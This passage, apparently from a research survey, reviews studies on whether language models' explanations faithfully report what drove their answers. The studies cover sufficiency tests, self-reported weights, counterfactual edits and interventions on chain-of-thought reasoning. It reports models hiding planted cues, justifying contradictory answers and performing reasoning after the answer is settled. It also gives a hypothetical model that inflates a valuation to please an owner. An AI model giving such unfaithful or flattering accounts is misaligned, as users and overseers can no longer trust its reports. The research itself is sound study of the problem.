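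These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Each score came from at most three trials, so the highest of 15 scores will often belong to a feature that scored high by luck. The models also chose features better than chance would, since the three they cited had an average necessity score of 0.58, slightly above the 0.56 of the three strongest they left out. In a second task, where models rated how risky a prompt was and cited risks from a list of eight categories, omissions were much rarer, at 26 percent for necessity and 9 percent for sufficiency. But each prompt contained only three or four risks, so the models had few to leave out.

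More reasoning seemed to help. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 left out a feature with a higher sufficiency score in 76 percent of advisor cases. The rate fell to 60, 48 and 40 percent as its reasoning effort rose from low to high. On risky prompts, the rate fell from 25 to 3 percent.

### Inputs that would fit the explanation

A fixed list of features makes the test possible, but few users ask for explanations in that form. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, extended the idea of sufficiency to ordinary sentences. With highlighted words, an experimenter can keep those words fixed and let the rest of the input vary. With a sentence, the whole input can vary as long as the explanation still fits it. The explanation is sufficient if the model's answers to all these inputs, taken together, match its answer to the original:

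p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x′) p(x′ | e)

The left side is the probability of each answer y given the original input x. The right side is the average probability of that answer over other inputs x′, weighted by how likely each x′ is given the explanation e. Dasgupta and colleagues had a similar idea in 2022, according to a catalogue of explanation tests from DFKI, a German centre for AI research. They checked whether other inputs with matching explanations also had matching outputs.

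Someone still has to supply the other inputs. Nguyen and colleagues have the model write them, which gives a test they call self-consistent sufficiency, or SCSuff:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. It reads the explanation and writes other inputs that would fit it.
3. It answers each of those inputs.
4. The experimenter compares these answers with the answer to the original question.

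The score uses information theory to compare the two sets of answer probabilities. Suppose a model answers that the man in his forties does not have heart disease, and explains that his electrocardiogram, cholesterol and blood pressure are normal. It then writes descriptions of ten patients with normal results, some of them in their seventies, and answers "no" for six and "yes" for four. The explanation must have left out something important, and the experimenter did not have to suspect in advance that it was age. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, by Admoni, Amir and colleagues, compares importance scores for the answer with those for the explanation. Nguyen and colleagues also see an advantage over this method, because importance scores do not directly assess the content of the explanation.

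### Sufficient for which inputs?

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the result can depend on which other inputs the experimenter considers. If a model gives different answers to inputs that all fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. A distribution is a set of possible inputs and the probability of each.

Suppose that, for patients with normal test results, the model answers "no" below the age of 60 and "yes" from 60 upwards. One clinic treats only people under 50, so the model answers "no" for all its patients with normal results, and an explanation that cites only the test results is fully sufficient there. At a second clinic, half of the patients with normal results are 60 or older. The model answers "no" for only half of the patients who fit the same explanation, although the model and the patient whose answer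 is being explained have not changed. The explanation would be fully sufficient at any clinic only if the model answered "no" for everyone with normal results.

A sufficiency score means little unless the experimenter also specifies the inputs. One option is to have the model write them, which Nguyen and colleagues regard as capturing the model's own beliefs about what the input could have been. But this favours the model, which can make up for a vague explanation by writing inputs very similar to the original. A doctor who read the same explanation might imagine much older patients, so the explanation could pass the test and still leave out something the doctor needed to know.

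Even in this favourable setting, Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient. SCSuff's results agreed with those of tests that target a particular factor, where the two could be compared. The SCSuff scores were only weakly related to a model's size, its accuracy or how uncertain its answers were. (An earlier abstract of the same work, *Sufficiency is Relative*, had called them uncorrelated.) Larger models did score better in Siegel and colleagues' tests, but the two findings need not conflict, because a model could become better at mentioning inserted words without giving enough information to determine its answer.

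Nguyen and colleagues also found that they could use the model's activations at the final token to predict which explanations would score highest and lowest. They suggest that this could help detect and improve insufficient explanations. But the activations might reflect the kind of question, if some kinds are harder to explain fully than others, so the finding doesn't show that they represent whether an explanation is incomplete. It also covers only the highest- and lowest-scoring explanations, not the many in between.

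### What completeness costs

An explanation that copies out the whole input can pass these tests as easily as it passes the inserted-word test. It would get a perfect sufficiency score from DeYoung and colleagues' formula, and it should do just as well on SCSuff, because the only input that fits it is the original. Measures of completeness therefore need to limit the explanation's length. For one version of their scores, DeYoung and colleagues allowed each method only as many words as people had highlighted on average in the same set of texts. Arunkumar V also reports what share of the facts in an explanation belong to a true reason, since an explanation that cites everything the applicant could change will always include a way to succeed.

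Longer explanations also mention more factors that made no difference. Siegel and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 72B scored as more faithful on correlation measures such as the Phi-CCT when its explanations were concise, partly because so few of the inserted words affected its answers. The table shows the Phi-CCT for two invented styles of explanation in two situations.

| | Concise | Comprehensive |
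|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned | 40% | 80% |
| Harmless words mentioned | 5% | 30% |
| Phi-CCT if half of all inserted words are influential | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Phi-CCT if one word in a hundred is influential | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The comprehensive style scores higher when influential words are common and lower when they are rare, even though neither style has changed. When almost every inserted word is harmless, mentioning harmless words lowers the score more than missing the few influential ones. How rare the influential words are depends mainly on how the experimenter chose the words to insert, so a correlation score is not enough to decide how long an explanation should be. Siegel and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions let users control the length of explanations, but did not clearly make the models better at mentioning influential words while leaving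 out harmless ones.

How long an explanation should be depends on how much a mistake would harm the reader. A housing applicant is much better off reading about one irrelevant rule than missing one that will lead to another refusal. When Arunkumar V told models to list every rule behind a refusal, explanations became more useful for every open-weight model that had room to improve. Without that instruction, the strongest commercial models already gave the applicant a possible way to succeed in 92 to 99 percent of refusals with several reasons. But in six of the nine tests of commercial models or of open-weight models with reasoning turned on, fewer than 80 percent of the explanations for refusals with four or more independent reasons would have worked.

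Some of the text in models' explanations adds little information. *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective* (Zahedzadeh and Bahrak, 2026) tested seven models on 2,590 school science questions. Each model explained its answers, then rewrote each explanation to be between 10 and 90 percent shorter. The researchers masked any text that gave away the answer. A small model, Qwen3 1.7B, then read each question with an explanation and gave a probability for each possible answer. Shorter explanations often supported the right answer about as well as the full ones did, but extreme cuts made them worse.

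Zahedzadeh and Bahrak use "sufficient" differently, to describe how strongly an explanation supports the correct answer, whatever led the model to its own. A model that had copied its answer from a planted cue could still get full marks for a short, sound scientific argument. The small model also answered 71 percent of the English questions correctly without an explanation, which left limited room for explanations to help. The experiment shows that a good justification can be short, but a faithful account of a decision with many causes may have to be longer.

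### Removing what the explanation left out

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of length by changing the answer instead of adding to the explanation. A helper model lists the concepts in a question, works out which ones the target model's explanation cited as influencing its answer, and deletes the others. The target model then answers the shortened question in a new session, where the deleted concepts can no longer influence it. If a model chose between two applicants for a nursing job and did not mention gender in its explanation, it would have to choose again without knowing their genders.

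On questions with a planted suggestion, a version of Matton and colleagues' correlation score for whole concepts rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. This was an easy case because each input was a question plus a single suggestion that the helper could remove cleanly. On questions designed to bring out social stereotypes, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma-4-12B but only from 0.78 to 0.79 for Qwen3.5-9B, and the margins of error were wide. Qwen3.5-9B tended to credit different concepts each time it answered the same question, so the helper deleted different things on each run and introduced about as many new hidden influences as it removed.

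The method does not address false reasons, and it can go wrong if the helper misreads the explanation or if deleting one concept changes the meaning of the rest. It can also remove information that should affect the decision, because Luo and colleagues designed it around the idea that hidden influences are often ones that should not, such as an applicant's gender. If a model based its heart-disease verdict partly on a patient's age but did not mention it, the helper would delete the age and ask the model again. The doctor would then get an answer that matched its explanation better but ignored a real risk factor.

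## Whether a model can say how much each factor counted and what would change its answer

Besides asking the heart-disease model for its reasons, a doctor could ask how much the patient's age counted compared with his cholesterol, or how much younger he would have to be for the answer to change. For Khalifa, understanding includes knowing how much each cause explains. Numerical answers are easier to check than reasons alone, because an experimenter can compare them directly with the model's behaviour.

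### Reporting the weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created models whose preferences they knew, by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini further training. They made up a shopping task for each of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, and always chose the option with the higher score:

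score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here w₁ to w₅ are the weights, and x₁ to x₅ are the option's features, such as floor area and ceiling height, converted to a common scale. The models learned from 50 of each character's choices but were never given the weights.

The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used these to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimates were close to the preset weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate sessions, the researchers showed the models more pairs of options and asked them to report how heavily they weighted each feature, without stating a choice. The models couldn't infer the weights from their own choices, which weren't shown in these sessions. They also couldn't guess the weights from common sense, since Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

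| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained in self-report, tested on other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untaught preferences, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untaught preferences, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

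To train the models in self-report, the researchers showed each one the correct weights for half of the characters and then tested it on the other half. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation anyone has found in a similar test of people is about 0.80.

The last two rows of the table concern 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had taught the models, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. Training in self-report also improved the reported weights for these characters, but the models could have used common sense both to make the choices and to report the weights. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* found that all but the smallest of its Qwen3 models reported their weights better than chance before learning any preferences, and suggested common sense as the reason.

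That paper repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report its new weights, so a model can apply a set of weights reliably without being able to report them. Early in one training run of the largest model, its choices already correlated strongly with the preset weights (0.82), but its reports correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). Later in the run, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had received no training in self-report. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between reports and choices ended up negative, meaning that their reports tended to run opposite to their behaviour. The researchers could not explain why.

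The reports above came from models that answered without reasoning first. When the researchers let the largest model reason, its reports were fairly accurate even early in training. The model may already have had the information but needed to reason before it could put it into words. This result comes from a single training run.

### What a high correlation can hide

Suppose a model chooses flats by the actual weights below, and reports the weights in the last column.

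| Feature | Actual weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 5 | 4 |
| Natural light | 3 | 4 |
| Ceiling height | 0 | 1 |
| Distance from the road | −2 | 0 |
| Age of the building | −4 | −3 |

The correlation is about 0.97, well above any in the experiments. But the reported weights include one for ceiling height, which had no effect, and none for distance from the road, which did. Two flats could be alike except that the first has the highest possible ceilings and is as far as possible from the road, while the second has the lowest ceilings and is as close as possible. The second flat scores 2 points higher under the actual weights, but the first scores 1 point higher under the reported weights, so a buyer who relied on the report would predict the wrong choice.

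A correlation also stays the same if the model adds a fixed amount to every weight. A report of 9, 7, 4, 2 and 0 would correlate perfectly with the actual weights, although it gives no feature a negative weight. The average error does reflect this shift, since it is 4 points for this report and only 1.2 for the one in the table.

### Naming the factor that mattered most

Most users would ask a simpler question, which is what factor mattered most. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked this of models that had received no special training. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, rated low, medium or high. After choosing, the model named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni also fitted a simple formula to each model's earlier choices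 and used it to work out which attribute had most strongly favoured the choice it predicted.

The formula predicted 80 percent of new choices, so the models were choosing fairly systematically. The attribute the model named matched the formula's in 61 percent of cases. A random guess among four attributes would match 25 percent of the time, or more often if the model guessed only among those that favoured its choice. Match rates ranged from 37 percent for GPT-5-nano on software without extended reasoning to 85 percent for GPT-5-mini on policies with it. Extended reasoning raised the match rate on every topic for three of the four model families. The rate fell for the fourth, Ministral, but that comparison was between two separately trained versions of the model.

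Some of the mismatches occurred where two attributes had nearly equal influence. In those cases, the models disagreed with the formula 42 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent where one attribute clearly had more influence. The formula can be wrong too, so Freedman and Toni tested 314 mismatches directly by removing one attribute from the description of both options. Removing the attribute the formula identified changed the choice in 59 percent of cases, and removing the one the model had named changed it in 36 percent. The models' answers weren't arbitrary, though, because when the researchers replaced a drug's durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as how symmetrical its packaging was, the models almost never named it.

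### The smallest change that would alter the answer

An experimenter can ask the model to edit an input so that its answer would change, instead of asking how much each factor counted. Researchers call the edited input a self-generated counterfactual. It is valid if the model gives a different answer when shown the edited input in a new session, and minimal if no smaller edit would have changed the answer.

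Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a 60-year-old man whose systolic blood pressure is 135. With his other details unchanged, it would predict no heart disease at 120 or below, and no smaller change to any other detail would alter the answer. The only valid and minimal counterfactual is therefore 120. If the model gives 130 as a reading that would have changed its answer, its counterfactual is invalid, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that a slight reduction would be enough. A counterfactual of 95 is valid but not minimal, and a doctor would learn very little from it about where the answer changes.

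Validity is easy to check, but minimality is much harder, because the experimenter has to know the model's answers to all the smaller changes. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, made this possible by using very simple inputs. Their heart-disease descriptions contained only age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, each with a limited set of values. The researchers asked each model about all 1,936 combinations, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. They did the same for income, which the models predicted from age and education, and for house prices, which they predicted from floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They then measured

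excess distance = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*)

where z is the original input, z′ is the model's counterfactual, and z* is the nearest input that changes the answer. The distance d divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results, so it runs from 0 to 1. If blood pressure in the example can vary by 100 points, a counterfactual of 95 is (40/100)/4 = 0.10 from the original, and 120 is (15/100)/4 = 0.0375 away. The excess distance is 0.0625.

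### Edits too large or too small

When the researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the seven models usually gave valid ones but made larger changes than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always gave valid counterfactuals on all three tasks, but its average excess distance was 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50, or half of the possible range, on heart disease. When o3 had to turn a cheap house into one worth more than $1.5 million, 46 percent of the time it chose the largest house available, which had 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of every kind of room.

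The researchers also asked the models for the smallest change that would work and explained how they would measure it. The models then usually changed too little to work, and average validity on the income task fell from 97 to 36 percent. The valid counterfactuals were much closer to the original (o3's average excess distance was 0.02 or less on every task), but models found a minimal one only 15 percent of the time on average, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any task.

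Mayne and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for the failures. The first was that the wording of the question might shift the point where the answer changes. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B about incomes in 50 wordings, 91 percent of its invalid counterfactuals failed under all of them. The second was that the models might be bad at calculating distances. Some were, but o3 picked the nearest of four houses in all 1,000 trials and still failed the main task.

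To find the smallest change that would alter its answer, a model has to predict its own answers to slightly different inputs. The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's chains of thought and found no sign that it was trying to do this. It often wrote as if the answer would come from another model that it could not examine. They then gave it a six-step plan for proposing candidates, predicting its own answer to each, and adjusting. Validity rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent, and the valid changes became slightly larger. The researchers suggest that standard training rewards models for learning about the world but never for predicting what they would do in another session.

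These results can be reconciled with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, in which explanations helped predictors foresee models' answers. An explanation can correctly indicate that lower blood pressure makes a model less likely to predict heart disease without identifying the blood pressure at which the model's answer changes.

### Film reviews and arithmetic

Validity depends heavily on the task. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that two small models changed their own verdicts on whether a text was positive or negative in at least 94 percent of cases. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) reports similarly high validity on film reviews for most of the seven models tested, but validity was between 0 and 13 percent on school maths problems.

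In one of these problems, a boy fills a box with 2 pounds of jelly beans, adds brownies until the weight triples, adds another 2 pounds of jelly beans, and then doubles the weight with gummy worms. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The right answer to the new problem is 22, and the model answered 26. It should have changed the first 2 pounds to 3.5. This failure is weak evidence about self-knowledge, because a person who couldn't do the algebra would fail in the same way.

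When the earlier answer and the request for a counterfactual stayed in the conversation, the share of valid counterfactuals on the maths problems rose to between 17 and 86 percent. But the model could see the target number and may often have repeated it, so experimenters need to check counterfactuals in a new session.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters on film reviews and pairs of sentences. Validity rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' tests without special instructions, the larger model of a family had higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons and lower validity in 5, so their results don't support their claim that smaller models tend to do better. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear benefit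 from general ability, but their smallest model already had 27 billion parameters and their tasks demanded more precision. Size may help a model write a sensible edit without helping it find exactly where its answer changes. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

Users can get valid counterfactuals without relying on the model's self-knowledge. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) had models write many varied counterfactuals and kept only those that passed a check. If each attempt independently has a 40 percent chance of working, five attempts will produce at least one valid counterfactual 92 percent of the time. On average, the method was 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard way of calculating how much each part of an input influenced the output. The user gets a true statement about what would change the answer, but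 its truth comes from the check, and a program that made random edits would eventually find a valid counterfactual too.

### Self-knowledge or a good guess

A model can often pass these tests with general knowledge of the task. Anyone can turn a positive film review into a negative one by replacing "excellent" with "terrible", and a model that reads reviews competently will change its verdict. One of the prompts in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* told the model to edit a paragraph so that it expressed the opposite sentiment, without mentioning the model's own verdict. Similarly, o3 didn't need to know its own price threshold to guess that a 10,000-square-foot house would be above it.

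Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models more often edited the words that people had marked as evidence, and concluded that these models were better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. But larger models may just classify reviews more as people do, so edits that would change a person's judgment also change their answers. Also, when the researchers told models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and matched the human markings better, but changed the model's answer less often.

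Stated rankings may reflect general knowledge in the same way. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) compared how models ranked the importance of features in a table with how much each feature actually influenced their answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was only 0.25. The stated rankings matched the statistical patterns in the data more closely than the features' actual influence did.

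Models can't guess random weights in this way, so the results of Plunkett and colleagues on taught preferences are the best evidence here that models can report something specific to themselves. But the researchers don't claim that their models looked inward. Learning to choose as Macbeth would might have separately taught a model to give the right weights when asked. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* uses the term "correct confabulator" for a model whose reports are accurate but come from a separate source like this. If further training changed such a model's choices, its reports might not change.

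Experimenters can also look for causes that are hard to guess. In *Would this change your answer?*, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum, and misstated the range of numbers the function could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 attempts. The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. The edits that made no difference had also seemed promising to the AI investigator that tried them, so a model couldn't do well by answering "yes" to every plausible edit. It could still do well by working out the likely cause from the text, as an outsider might.

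## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, an experimenter can change the reasoning as well as the question. If the experimenter removes a step or adds a mistake and the answer stays the same, the answer probably didn't depend on that part of the reasoning. Such experiments test causal faithfulness (whether the reasoning contributed to the answer), but they don't directly test explanatory faithfulness (whether the reasoning describes the decision correctly). *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes causal faithfulness as a path from the question through the reasoning to the answer, and unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut from the question directly to the answer.

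A model's reasoning can be faithful in helping produce the answer without being faithful in reporting what influenced it, and vice versa. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with a planted cue, such as a professor's opinion, and measured the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a small model trained on the written reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. On common-sense questions, its reasoning often made the cued answer steadily more probable without ever acknowledging the cue, so the text helped produce the answer but left out an important reason for it. On some graduate-level science questions, QwQ-32B accurately acknowledged using the cue, but the cued answer was already highly probable before the reasoning began, so writing it out made little difference.

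### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried four interventions on a model with 175 billion parameters. Most later experiments build on these interventions. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and its reasoning averaged four sentences, which is short by present standards.

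Two of the interventions test whether the model's answer was fixed before it reasoned. In one, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In the other, they used a language model to put a mistake into one sentence, then had the target model continue from there. One question said that 30 percent of a population own a television and that 24 percent of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2 percent of the population. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model calculated 6 percent and chose a wrong option.

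The scores below show roughly how often the answer changed when the researchers cut or corrupted the reasoning, averaged across all the places where they did so. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Questions | Cutting short | Inserted mistake | Change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 points |
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| Exams in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
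| Completing a text | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

Reasoning changed the model's answer on more than 60 percent of the algebra problems, but on less than 10 percent of the questions in three school science sets. On the logic questions, it affected the answers without improving them. Lanham and colleagues do not treat a low score as proof that an explanation is false, since a model could accurately describe a decision it had already made.

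The other two interventions test whether the reasoning helps for some reason other than its apparent meaning. Any extra text gives a model more computation before it answers. To test whether this explains the benefit, the researchers replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, some as long as the longest chain of thought for that question, and accuracy did not rise. A model might also encode useful information in its punctuation or choice of words. When another model paraphrased the reasoning without seeing the question, accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task. These results count against both explanations for this model, but other models could learn to use extra text or wording in these ways.

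*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses filler to test whether the answer depends on the reasoning at all. It replaces the whole chain of thought with a single ellipsis and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes.

A high score for dependence can also be a sign of poor reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) reports that when developers rewarded models for high scores on tests that cut the text, the models wrote shorter and less informative reasoning, which left the answer closer to a guess and so more likely to change. When the tests inserted mistakes instead, the models explored less and corrected themselves less. A model that corrects a planted error scores lower than one that copies the error into its answer, even if both rely on their written reasoning.

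### Making the model forget a step

Deleting a sentence from the reasoning does not delete the fact from the model. If the sentence says that copper conducts electricity, the model probably still knows this from training and can use it anyway. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore tried to remove the knowledge itself. They took one sentence of a chain of thought at a time and adjusted some of the model's parameters so that it became less likely to write that sentence. The altered model then answered the question directly, without reasoning in writing. The score for a step was

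p(y | M) − p(y | M′)

where y is the original answer, M is the original model and M′ is the altered one. If forgetting any single step changed the answer, the researchers counted the whole chain of thought as faithful.

The study tested four small models on four sets of questions, using only questions that each model answered the same way with and without written reasoning. Making a model forget a reasoning step changed the answer for 22 to 71 percent of the chains of thought, depending on the model and the questions. Inserting mistakes into the reasoning changed the answer for 16 to 65 percent, and changed it less often than forgetting did in 12 of the 16 pairings of model and question set. People's opinions of which steps supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of forgetting those steps.

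This test shows whether the model relies on the knowledge that a step expresses, which is closer to explanatory faithfulness. It does not show whether written reasoning produces the answer, because the altered model writes nothing before it answers. Tutek and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, since the forgetting may not work fully, or the model may have another route to the same answer. But forgetting can also do accidental damage, and on average it changed between 0.5 and 5 percent of the answers to other questions from the same set. If each forgotten step had a 4 percent chance of changing an answer by accident, a five-step chain of thought would have about an 18 percent chance of passing the test that way.

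### Contradictory answers, each with a justification

Models also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has interfered with them or their text. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models to compare two things, then asked the same question with the two things swapped. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200. Each argument looks reasonable alone, but a model that applied the first one consistently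 would have answered yes to the second question.

The researchers put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than on the other, leaned towards yes or no across similar questions, and did worse on the version where that lean pointed to the wrong answer. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 13.49 percent of pairs. The rate was 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

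These low rates may understate how often the reasoning was unfaithful, because the method can't detect a lean that happens to favour the right answer, or one too weak to make the model wrong most of the time. The contradictions might also arise because swapping the two things leads a model to recall different facts, such as different release dates for the same film, and reason honestly from them. For the typical model with enough cases to analyse, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts and no change of argument. In another 18 percent, the model kept the same facts but changed its argument, which different recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that the models' activations partly revealed the lean before any reasoning began.

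A model can also give opposite answers with almost the same reasoning. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed eight models documents that contradicted the true answers to factual questions. For obscure facts, he compared two situations. In one, the model's earlier answer appeared in the conversation before the document. In the other, the instructions told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might be wrong. In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's claim in one situation and rejected it in the other.

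Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" from the reasoning and used a language model to score how similar the remaining texts were. Pairs with opposite answers scored 0.784 on average, compared with 0.817 for pairs with the same answer and 0.140 for texts about unrelated questions. In one pair, a document described Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Both times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that he was a Japanese astronomer and guitar teacher who co-discovered a comet in 1965. It then accepted in one case that another Tsutomu Seki might be a politician, and rejected the document's claim in the other.

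This shows that most of the text was background knowledge that didn't determine the answer. It is weaker evidence that the models hid their reasons, because two texts about the same astronomer will look alike even if they argue for different conclusions. The phrases Jeripity Venkata removed may also have explained why a model relied on the document or its own memory. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. In the five pairs of its answers that Jeripity Venkata read, it cited specific facts when the conversation already contained its earlier answer, and wrote that it lacked specific knowledge when the instructions told it to rely on its own knowledge.

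The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On the obscure questions, they tended to give lower ratings when they accepted the document, and slightly higher ratings when they had known the fact beforehand (a correlation of 0.134). So the rating might tell a reader a little more about the decision than the argument does, but still not much.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

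Current reasoning models write far more than four sentences, and only part of what they write seems to affect the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) cut off the reasoning of three open-weight models after each sentence on maths, logic and science problems, leaving out problems that a model could answer correctly without reasoning. Typically, the probability of the model's final answer rose sharply after one sentence and barely changed after that. Gemma 4 26B often reached this point after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent.

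The researchers then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition maths problems. The model kept its answer in 61 percent of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers up to the decisive sentence, and in 95 percent when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. When the early numbers were changed, the model had no later text to help it recover, but when the later numbers were changed, it still had the whole early part intact. Much of the later text consisted of the model doubting or rechecking its answer. Such checks may leave the answer unchanged when the earlier work is correct but still help when it contains an error.

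Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. On easy questions that mostly required recall, they could read the final answer from the models' activations long before it appeared in the written reasoning. Stopping the reasoning early cut up to 80 percent of the text on these questions with similar accuracy, but only up to 30 percent on difficult science questions. The written reasoning changed direction almost only in responses where the activations also showed a large shift towards another answer. This is consistent with the finding that much rechecking has no effect, because a response can contain one real change of mind and many checks that don't affect the answer.

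Boppana and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family made more difference. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) supports the role of difficulty. In its tests of eight open-weight models, steps that contributed nothing appeared on several tasks with simple answers but not on competition maths or graduate-level science.

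### Problems too hard to solve without writing

The influence of difficulty suggests an argument for trusting written reasoning on hard problems. As *Opening the Black Box* (2026) explains, a model can do only a limited number of operations in sequence while producing a token, but each token it writes becomes input for further computation. Suppose a problem takes a hundred operations, each needing the previous result, and a model can do only ten per token. If the model solves such problems reliably, some of the intermediate results must pass through the text. If the model also can't hide them in its phrasing, a reader should be able to find them in the text.

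Lanham and colleagues tested part of this argument with addition problems of between 2 and 16 numbers. At any given model size, reasoning changed the answer more often when the sums were harder. On the same sums, it changed larger models' answers less often, so the effect depends on how hard the problem is for the particular model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern when they changed one step of a model's reasoning and had the model continue from there. In Gemma 2 9B, the error carried through to the answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school maths, 22.3 percent on exam questions in many subjects and 40.9 percent on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The last figure is probably too high, because human checkers judged that some of those wrong answers did not come from the inserted error, but the three sets of problems stayed in the same order under the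 checkers' own labels.

A model can follow an inserted error without needing the text for a long computation. Among the exam subjects, errors carried through most often on "global facts" (53.7 percent), where questions mainly call for recall. The most likely explanation is that the model hadn't learned the facts and relied on whatever its reasoning stated. Training matters too. A small DeepSeek model trained on reasoning followed the inserted error in only 16.8 percent of cases on the hard tasks, although it was much less accurate than Gemma on those tasks even before the error was inserted. To apply the argument to a problem, an experimenter needs to show that the model can't solve it without writing out its reasoning.

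Even then, the argument covers only the steps that the model could not do without writing them down. Suppose a company's owner asks a model what the company is worth and mentions that he hopes to sell. The model assumes that profits will grow by 8 percent a year and works through twenty years of figures. The valuation may depend on every line of arithmetic, and every line may be correct. But the model may have picked 8 percent over 3 percent because the owner wanted a high price. That choice takes little computation, so the model can make it without writing down the reason.

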